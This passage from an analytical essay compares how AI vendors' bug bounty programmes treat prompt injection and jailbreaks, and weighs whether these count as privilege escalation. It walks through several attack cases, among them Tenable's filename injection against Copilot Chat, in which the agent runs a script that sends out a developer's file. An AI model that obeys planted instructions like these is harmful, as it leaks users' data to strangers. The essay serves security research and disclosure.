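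- A user could run commands in Copilot's isolated Linux environment.

These are four cases if direct and indirect injection are counted separately. According to HackingPassion, Microsoft replied that they "do not qualify as security vulnerabilities". TecnetOne's summary of Microsoft's reasons is that the behaviour crossed no defined security boundary, affected only the user's own session, and gave nobody unauthorized data or escalated privileges.

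Russell answered that Anthropic's Claude had refused the same inputs. He argued that if a competitor can block them, the problem is poor validation by Microsoft, not an unavoidable limitation of language models. Other commentators disagreed, saying that models can't reliably distinguish instructions from data and that Copilot's behaviour was a known consequence.

This disagreement is about whether Microsoft could have prevented the behaviour, which doesn't determine whether it was a vulnerability. How dangerous a fault is doesn't depend on how easy it is to fix. Microsoft considers prompt injection an inherent risk of current models but still rates the worst cases Critical.

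Extracting the system prompt is out of scope under the rules. TecnetOne reports that OWASP also doesn't consider exposure of the prompt a vulnerability in itself, but does see a real risk if the prompt contains sensitive data or enforces a security policy. Neither account of the dispute mentions such data or policies in Copilot's prompt.

The boundary is between the isolated environment and the rest of Microsoft's systems, so running commands inside the environment doesn't cross it either, if Copilot is supposed to run code there. Tao and colleagues' example of elevation of privilege was breaking out of such an environment, and Russell isn't reported to have done that.

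The upload bypass is Russell's strongest complaint, because he got around a restriction that TecnetOne says exists for security reasons. The Windows rules have a category for bypassing security features, which the AI rules lack. But neither account identifies anyone the filter protected other than the user uploading the file, and such a filter is different from one that protects a shared server. Based on these second-hand accounts, Microsoft was probably right that Russell had not elevated his privileges.

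### Flaws that matter only in combination

A stronger criticism is that the bug bar lets Microsoft ignore a weakness until somebody combines it with others in a damaging attack. HackingPassion contrasts the closed reports with Reprompt, which Microsoft patched about a week later, and says the company dismissed researchers and was then proved wrong.

Reprompt is poor evidence for this. Varonis had reported that attack in August 2025, so the patch doesn't show that Russell's findings were dangerous. SearchLeak is better evidence, because it combined three weaknesses that CPO Magazine describes as not very concerning individually. Someone who found the injection but no way to get data out might have received the same answer as Russell. They would then have a reason to keep quiet until they found the missing parts, and an attacker might find them first.

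Microsoft considers chains of vulnerabilities, but the researcher has to demonstrate them. For example, the Copilot terms exclude web redirects unless they combine with another vulnerability to produce a more severe one. In 2023, Microsoft encouraged researchers to report out-of-scope findings through the affected product's feedback channel, as they would other non-security bugs. This gives the product team a chance to fix a weakness early, but the researcher has little incentive to report it and no assurance that anyone will act.

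Microsoft reports that indirect prompt injection is among the most common techniques in the AI vulnerability reports it receives, and any product that reads outside text is exposed to it. If every successful injection got a high severity without a demonstrated effect, the ones that expose somebody's mail would be harder to find. The criticism is therefore a more persuasive argument for rewarding and tracking partial findings than for calling each one an elevation of privilege.

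### An instruction in a file name

*Github Copilot Chat Prompt Injection via Filename*, by the security company Tenable, describes a harder case, an attack on the coding assistant Copilot Chat running in agent mode in the Visual Studio Code editor. Copilot Chat included the names of files in the current folder in its prompt. Tenable put an instruction in a file's name, directing any AI assistant to read the file and follow the instructions inside.

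1. An attacker puts the file in a shared code project, along with a malicious setup script.
2. A developer downloads the project, opens it and types anything to Copilot Chat, even "hello".
3. The model obeys the file name, reads the file and finds an instruction to run the script.
4. The script reads a file on the developer's computer and sends it to the attacker's website.

The attack didn't work every time, and some actions required the developer's approval. Tenable pointed out that people may approve an agent's actions quickly without fully understanding them, and that running a setup script is plausible in many projects. Tenable also tried a version without the script, in which the agent sent the data itself. This version let an attacker add fewer files, but the victim had to approve more actions.

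Tenable first contacted GitHub, which accepts reports only through its own programme, and then submitted the finding to MSRC on August 6, 2025. On October 3, Microsoft replied that this was not a security vulnerability because the behaviour matched the intended design of Workspace Trust. Workspace Trust is a Visual Studio Code feature that asks whether the user trusts a folder's authors before the editor may run code from it automatically.

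The report looks Important if judged by the AI table alone. The attacker starts out able to add files to a project and, after some interaction from the developer, runs code with the developer's permissions. Microsoft had also accepted code execution through GitHub Copilot as a vulnerability in CVE-2025-53773. Microsoft considers Tenable's case different because the developer had already trusted the folder.

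In terms of *A* and *D*, Microsoft was in effect arguing that trusting the folder had enlarged *A*, the set of actions the folder's author was authorized to take. If the author may already run code on the developer's computer, they gain nothing by using Copilot to run it. The argument is coherent and explains why the result can look like elevation of privilege to Tenable but not to Microsoft.

But the argument depends on what the developer meant to authorize. A developer might trust a folder so that the editor can build and test its code, without expecting that greeting an AI assistant would run a script. They may also have trusted the folder before they started using an agent. In the Windows rules, intended behaviour can make a flaw more severe, whereas here it was Microsoft's reason for finding no flaw. The two positions are consistent only if the developer's trust covered what the agent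 did.

Tenable reproduced the attack again on October 20, and two days later Microsoft said it was sharing the information with its engineers. In its advisory, Tenable rates the flaw Medium and says that no fix will be released.

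## What other vendors' bounty programmes accept

Microsoft refuses to pay for a jailbreak that affects only the person who typed it. Google and OpenAI also exclude such jailbreaks from their main bounty programmes, and GitHub pays nothing for merely steering its assistant. Google, OpenAI and GitHub may all pay for an injection that lets a stranger read or change somebody else's data.

Companies also exclude flaws that take a lot of work to judge or can't be fixed, so the exclusions don't establish that these injections cross a boundary and jailbreaks don't. OpenAI and Anthropic even run separate programmes specifically for jailbreaks. A company's reasons for an exclusion are therefore better evidence than the exclusion itself.

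### GitHub

GitHub already knows that text hidden in an issue, a comment or a file can influence its Copilot assistant. Under GitHub's terms as of November 2026, a report that shows only this influence earns nothing. An injection may earn a reward if it has a concrete security impact, such as:

- privilege escalation, or getting around an authorization rule or policy;
- exposing data from another customer or repository;
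- taking an unauthorized action without the confirmation that the user should have had to give.

GitHub thus uses "privilege escalation" for a possible result of an injection, not for the injection itself. It lists exposed data separately, although a stranger who reads a private repository has also gained access they did not have before.

GitHub's rules for Copilot's coding agent are more specific. Someone assigns the agent an issue, such as a bug report, and the agent works in an environment limited to the issue's repository. It then proposes changes in a pull request for a person to review. GitHub names that environment as the security boundary. A report qualifies if the agent reaches a secret or repository outside it, or if the agent's changes reach a protected branch without the required review. A report doesn't qualify if it shows only that an issue's text influenced the agent's work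 inside the repository.

An outsider who steers the agent this way gains something, because the agent can write to the repository and the outsider perhaps can't. The gain is usually small, since on a public project the outsider could have proposed the same change under their own name, and either way a person has to review it.

GitHub's rule for its MCP server is harder to defend as a test of privilege. The server gives an AI assistant access to GitHub through the user's credentials. A report qualifies only if it shows the server returning data or taking an action that those credentials don't allow. Helen's forwarded mail would fail an equivalent test, because her mail server did only what her credentials allowed. The test compares the action with *D*, the assistant's authority, and leaves out *A*, the stranger's authority.

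This may be because GitHub runs the server, but the assistant that treated a stranger's text as an instruction may be another company's product, which GitHub can't fix. The stranger gains just as much whichever company is responsible. It is also unclear how this rule fits with GitHub's general rule that an injection exposing another repository's data may earn a reward.

If a user approves a change that Copilot has described, GitHub treats the result as the user's own decision, even if a stranger's text influenced the suggestion. This is reasonable if the description was accurate, but much less so if the stranger's text also made it misleading.

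### Google

Google began paying for flaws in generative AI in October 2023. Google's *Celebrating One Year of AI Bug Bounties at Alphabet* reported over 140 submissions and more than $50,000 in rewards. About one in six reports led to a mitigation by a product team, a rate similar to that of Google's other bounties.

Google had left jailbreaks out from the start, and gave its reasons:

- They typically affect only the user's own session, which makes it hard to assess their impact on users.
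- It is hard to tell whether two jailbreaks are duplicates, and Google rewards only the first person to report a flaw.
- A model may have infinitely many jailbreaks, so it may be infeasible to mitigate them all.

Duplicate jailbreak reports are hard to identify. Suppose one researcher gets a napalm recipe from a model with a prompt about a grandmother, and another gets it with a prompt about a retired chemistry teacher. In ordinary software, engineers can often tell whether two reports concern the same bug by checking whether one patch fixes both. But training a model to refuse the grandmother prompt may leave the teacher prompt working, even if both exploit the same weakness.

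Only the reason about the user's own session has much to do with privileges, and Google presented even that as a difficulty in assessing impact. It also said that jailbreaks have "real, negative effects" and planned to give researchers grants to study them, partly to find ways to classify their impact and recognize duplicates.

Google's *Abuse Vulnerability Reward Program Rules*, as of March 2025, covered AI flaws as part of a programme for "abuse risks". Google distinguished these from security vulnerabilities, which require a fix. An abuse risk is often inherent in a useful feature, which should stay available with better protection. The rules accepted two kinds of prompt injection:

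- those that are invisible to the victim and change the victim's account or assets;
- those that affect a tool whose response is used to make decisions directly affecting other people.

If the recruiter's system were a Google product, the CV with the hidden instruction would fall under the second kind, and nobody would have to decide whether the candidate had used the recruiter's authority. Google also accepted the extraction of a system prompt that contained sensitive information, whereas Microsoft excludes such extraction.

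But Google excluded harmful uses of AI that other tools already made possible. Its example was using AI to find a vulnerability in open-source software when public analysis tools could find the same one. This rule would probably have excluded most of what Amazon's researchers got from Fable 5, and Anthropic's severity scale has a similar test.

In October 2025, Google opened a dedicated AI programme and put its rewards for abuse and security issues in a single table. According to SecurityWeek's *Google Offers Up to $20,000 in New AI Bug Bounty Program*, the highest base reward is for attacks that modify a victim's account or data, which Google calls "rogue actions". These earn up to $20,000 in flagship products, such as Search and the Gemini apps, and up to $15,000 in standard ones, such as AI Studio. Stealing sensitive data earns up to $15,000 in either category.

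Some prompt injections qualify for Google's AI bounty programme, although SecurityWeek reports that they are out of scope, along with jailbreaks and alignment issues. OODA Loop's *Google’s AI bounty program pays bug hunters up to $30K* gives two of Google's examples of qualifying attacks, and both are injections. One makes Google Home unlock a door, much as in Ji and colleagues' smart-home test. The other summarizes all of someone's email and sends the summary to the attacker. The exclusion makes sense if it covers only injections that change what a model writes, because Google says a bounty programme is the wrong format for "content-related issues". Google asks users to report those through the product instead, so that the report includes details such as which model they used.

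### OpenAI

OpenAI divides jailbreaks and prompt injection among three programmes. On March 25, 2026, OpenAI (2026) announced a public Safety Bug Bounty for risks that matter "even if they don't meet the criteria for a security vulnerability". It covers third-party text that hijacks a victim's agent into taking a harmful action or leaking the victim's sensitive information. The hijacking must work at least 50% of the time.

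OpenAI's rules also require material harm and a clear set of steps for fixing the problem, according to ITPro's *OpenAI is cracking down on AI misuse with a new bug bounty*. Researchers may attack only their own test accounts. OpenAI said that the programme rewards bug fixes and can't reward requests for general improvements. The top reward at launch was $7,500, according to SecurityWeek, which lists the Atlas browser, Codex and Operator among the agents covered.

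OpenAI's safety programme excludes jailbreaks, which the company handles in private campaigns. Anything that lets users reach "features, data, or functionalities beyond authorized permissions" goes to its older Security Bug Bounty.

That last phrase is very close to the definition of elevation of privilege. OpenAI sends such flaws to one programme and hijacked agents to another, so it apparently doesn't regard hijacking an agent as elevation of privilege by default. One explanation is that OpenAI is thinking of the *user's* permissions, which don't change when a stranger's email hijacks Helen's agent. The stranger may not even be a user of the product.

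The division is only weak evidence that OpenAI has rejected the label. It announced the safety programme for problems that might not count as security vulnerabilities, but didn't claim that none of them do. The same staff assess reports for both programmes and may move a report from one to the other. OpenAI's earlier terms for the security programme allowed rewards for problems with prompts and responses if they had an additional, directly verifiable security impact. An injection that exposed someone's mail could plausibly have met that condition.

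The choice between OpenAI's safety and security programmes now matters financially. Clubic's *Jusqu'à 172 000 dollars pour découvrir une faille dans ChatGPT* reports that OpenAI raised its security rewards on November 2, 2026. In OpenAI's example, a flaw that lets an attacker take over a ChatGPT account with one click would earn $51,577 with bonuses, up from $6,500. The old reward was slightly below the safety programme's maximum of $7,500, so in March a researcher would have lost little by having a hijacked agent classed as a safety issue. The new reward is almost seven times that maximum. An account takeover is usually more serious than one hijacked task, but the difference still gives researchers a reason to describe an injection as unauthorized access.

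OpenAI now offers a base reward of $30,000 for critical flaws in its core products and $100,000 for exceptional ones, or up to $172,000 with bonuses, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI raises top bug bounty payout to $172,000 with bonuses* (2026). High-quality reports earn more because a reliable demonstration helps engineers isolate a bug and see when an attacker could exploit it.

### Programmes that pay for jailbreaks

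The jailbreaks OpenAI pays for are "universal" ones in biology. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Bio Bounty Program* (2026) offered $25,000 for the first prompt that got the model to answer five biosafety questions from a clean chat without triggering moderation. Only vetted researchers could take part, and they had to keep their prompts and findings confidential. OpenAI (2026) made the programme permanent in July, extended it to GPT-5.6 and later models, and doubled the reward to $50,000.

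Anthropic has similar programmes. It defines a universal jailbreak as a general technique that reliably gets a model to violate policy, whatever the request. Through its Model Safety Bug Bounty, it looks for techniques that defeat its Constitutional Classifiers, the filters that guard against jailbreaks on deployed models. In an earlier round, researchers tested an updated version that Anthropic had not yet deployed publicly, so that they could find weaknesses before customers depended on it. Anthropic also intends the permanent programme to test whether its monitoring detects attacks, and to give people one legitimate channel for reporting jailbreaks that are already public.

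The newer programme for Fable 5 concerns cyber jailbreaks, which need not be universal. Anthropic is developing the severity scale for these jailbreaks with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others. It hopes a common scale will let developers and governments discuss the risks of a jailbreak in consistent terms.

In *Anthropic Cyber Jailbreak Bug Bounty & Severity Framework (Para Fable o "Mythos")* (El lado del mal, 2026), the security researcher Chema Alonso considers the Fable programme a big change in how seriously companies take jailbreaks, and notes that OpenAI's ChatGPT bounty still excluded them in July. Alonso argues that a jailbreak expands what an attacker can do merely by having access to a vulnerable model. This is a good reason to pay for jailbreaks, but it doesn't show that they elevate privilege, because a model that never had safeguards would expand the attacker's abilities in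 the same way without anyone exceeding their rights.

### The terms compared

| Programme | Jailbreaks | Direct injection | Indirect injection with effects | Proof required | Top reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GitHub Copilot | No separate rule, but off-topic chats don't qualify | Only with a concrete security impact | Accepted if the impact is concrete | A demonstration of the impact | – |
| Google's AI programme | Excluded | Excluded if it affects only content | Accepted | Harm to a victim's account or data, or another listed effect | $20,000 base, up to $30,000 in all |
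| OpenAI Safety Bug Bounty | Excluded | No separate rule | Accepted | Success at least 50% of the time, material harm and a clear fix | $7,500 at launch |
| OpenAI Security Bug Bounty | Excluded | Only with a verifiable security impact | Only with a verifiable security impact | Verifiable impact, with a bonus for a high-quality report | $100,000 base, up to $172,000 in all |
| OpenAI Bio Bounty | Universal ones | – | – | One prompt that clears the whole test | $50,000 |
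| Anthropic Model Safety Bug Bounty | Universal ones | – | – | A technique that works reliably, whatever the request | – |
| Anthropic's Fable 5 programme | Cyber jailbreaks | – | – | – | – |

The programmes agree most in the fourth column. Every programme that deals with indirect injection may pay for it if it affects someone else, though OpenAI requires more reliable attacks than GitHub does. The programmes differ most on jailbreaks, with positions ranging from exclusion to a $50,000 reward, and one company takes both of those positions.

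### What 264 companies' policies contain

These are some of the largest AI companies. Piao, Li and Woods (2025) examined the disclosure policies of a broader group of 264 companies with substantial AI products in *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features*. The study first appeared in September 2025 as *Measuring the Vulnerability Disclosure Policies of AI Vendors*, and its present title quotes Google's abuse rules.

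Piao and colleagues took the companies from product lists by Gartner, a market research firm. They searched for each company's policy on its website, on bounty platforms and through search engines, and found 168 policies. Two of the researchers independently classified a sample of 100 passages about AI and agreed well (Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, was 0.816), and one of them then classified the rest. The team also used archived pages to trace changes since 2018.

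They sorted the companies into three groups:

- **Proactive (46 companies, 17%):** these explain how to report at least some AI problems.
- **Silent (115, 44%):** these accept vulnerability reports but have no rules about AI.
- **Restrictive (103, 39%):** 96 of these have no reporting channel at all, and the other seven refuse reports about AI.

Among the policies that do mention particular AI flaws, the treatment depends heavily on the kind of flaw:

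| Kind of flaw | Times in scope | Times out of scope | Share in scope |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data access | 9 | 0 | 100% |
| Authorization | 8 | 0 | 100% |
| Prompt injection | 10 | 4 | 71% |
| Harmful or insecure output | 10 | 12 | 45% |
| Jailbreaking | 3 | 8 | 27% |
| Hallucination | 1 | 6 | 14% |

These percentages cover only the few policies that mention each flaw, so the 71% acceptance figure for prompt injection does not apply to AI companies as a whole. If each mention comes from a different company, about 4% of the 264 companies explicitly accept prompt injection, under 2% exclude it and about 95% don't list it either way. For jailbreaks, the figures are about 1%, 3% and 96%.

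A company may still accept reports of AI vulnerabilities if its policy doesn't mention them. The policy of Cursor, a coding company, didn't, but Cursor had fixed a flaw that let a prompt injection make its agent run arbitrary code.

Piao and colleagues conclude that AI flaws are most likely to be in scope if the policy describes them by the security property they violate. Like the threat models, the table mixes results (the top two rows) with techniques (prompt injection and jailbreaking), so its rows can overlap. Someone who used an injection to read another customer's files could report it as prompt injection or as unauthorized data access. Based on these figures, it is more likely to be in scope as unauthorized data access.

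Meta is one of nine companies that Piao and colleagues call "active supporters" of AI reports, along with Google, Microsoft and Anthropic. Its policy puts considerable emphasis on stolen models and adversarial examples, which are inputs altered to fool a model. Meta excludes some AI issues because they "cannot consistently be reproduced" and reduces a payout if, for example, the flaw gave only limited internal access. The reduction is closer to a test of privilege than the exclusion is, because it depends on how much access the attacker gained rather than how well a researcher can demonstrate the flaw.

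Piao and colleagues' figures stop at August 2025, before Google's AI programme and OpenAI's Safety Bug Bounty began, and the study lists OpenAI among the companies that directed AI issues to a separate channel without a reward. Some of the earlier history is also doubtful. The study gives both March and June 2020 as the date Asana began accepting prompt injection, but the term only came into use in 2022.

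### Does an exclusion mean there is no boundary?

Piao and colleagues also counted the reasons that companies give for excluding AI flaws. These cover all kinds of AI flaw, not just the two attacks:

| Reason | Companies | Does it bear on whether there is a boundary? |
|---|---|---|
| Too little demonstrable impact | 8 | Partly |
| The model is behaving as expected | 7 | Yes, if the company means that users may do this |
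| Not reproducible | 5 | No |
| Low risk, accepted as a trade-off | 4 | No |
| No direct fix | 2 | No |

Eleven of these 26 reasons are practical and would apply equally to a real elevation of privilege. For example, a company might accept a small risk that an employee can read a colleague's calendar because preventing this would make the calendar too awkward to use, but it would still be horizontal escalation.

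OpenAI's earlier security terms list both types of exclusion together. They exclude jailbreaks because safety issues "are not individual, discrete bugs that can be directly fixed". They also exclude running Python code inside ChatGPT's sandbox, an isolated environment, because OpenAI offers this as a feature. Researchers who think they have escaped the sandbox must include the output of a command that identifies the machine, so that OpenAI can check. The sandbox exclusion shows where OpenAI thinks the boundary is, because running code is allowed inside the sandbox but is a vulnerability outside it. The jailbreak exclusion doesn't show whether OpenAI considers refusals a boundary, since OpenAI could consider them one and still be unable to fix them one prompt at a time.

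Rules about proof are no better as evidence of what counts as elevation of privilege. Suppose a hidden instruction hijacks Helen's agent 30% of the time. That is below OpenAI's 50% threshold, but an attacker can send more than one email. If the attempts were independent, five emails would have about an 83% chance (1 − 0.7^5) of succeeding at least once. A stranger who gets Helen's mail on the fourth attempt has gained as much as one who gets it on the first. OpenAI's threshold is still sensible, because engineers have to reproduce an attack before they can fix it. Google has described how hard this is with a model whose answers vary, because its staff may not know whether they are making a mistake, the report is wrong, or the attack works about once in a hundred attempts.

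Google also doesn't pay for duplicates. If two people report the same flaw in a website's access control, it pays only the first, even though the second also found an elevation of privilege.

The programmes for universal jailbreaks are further evidence that practical concerns explain much of the exclusion, because their design deals with most of Google's objections. A fixed set of questions makes the impact easier to assess. Paying for the first prompt that clears all of them, as OpenAI did in April, largely avoids arguments about duplicates. Requiring one technique to work on every question reduces the endless supply of jailbreaks to a number a company can afford to reward. OpenAI needn't have changed its view of what a jailbreak is between its two policies, since it had found a format in which it could judge the reports.

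GitHub provides the strongest case for reading an exclusion as a statement about boundaries, because it explicitly gives that reason. It excludes reports that someone can get more Copilot usage than they paid for, because usage limits are "billing matters rather than security boundaries". A report becomes eligible if the person uses up another organization's allowance or reads another customer's payment data. GitHub doesn't promise to defend usage limits as a security boundary, but it hasn't authorized anyone to exceed them, and it handles such cases as abuse. A user who exceeds them has gained a capability without authorization, which is elevation of privilege in the weak sense, although GitHub wouldn't call it a vulnerability.

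Google's point that jailbreaks usually affect only the user's own session is weaker evidence. It applies to an ordinary chatbot, but a session can contain something its user isn't entitled to. The customer who got staff procedures from the chatbot of Quarkslab's client did so in their own session, and a Fable 5 user who obtained help reserved for vetted customers would too.

It is equally risky to infer a security boundary from a bounty payment. OpenAI's reward for a universal biology jailbreak is more than six times the maximum its safety programme offered at launch for hijacking somebody's agent, although the hijacking is much more clearly an elevation of privilege. The larger reward presumably reflects how much harm the model's answers could do. Google's abuse programme also offered rewards for ways to post enough fake Maps reviews, undetected, to change a business's rating. The attacker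 needs no extra privilege to do this, because Google lets every user post reviews.
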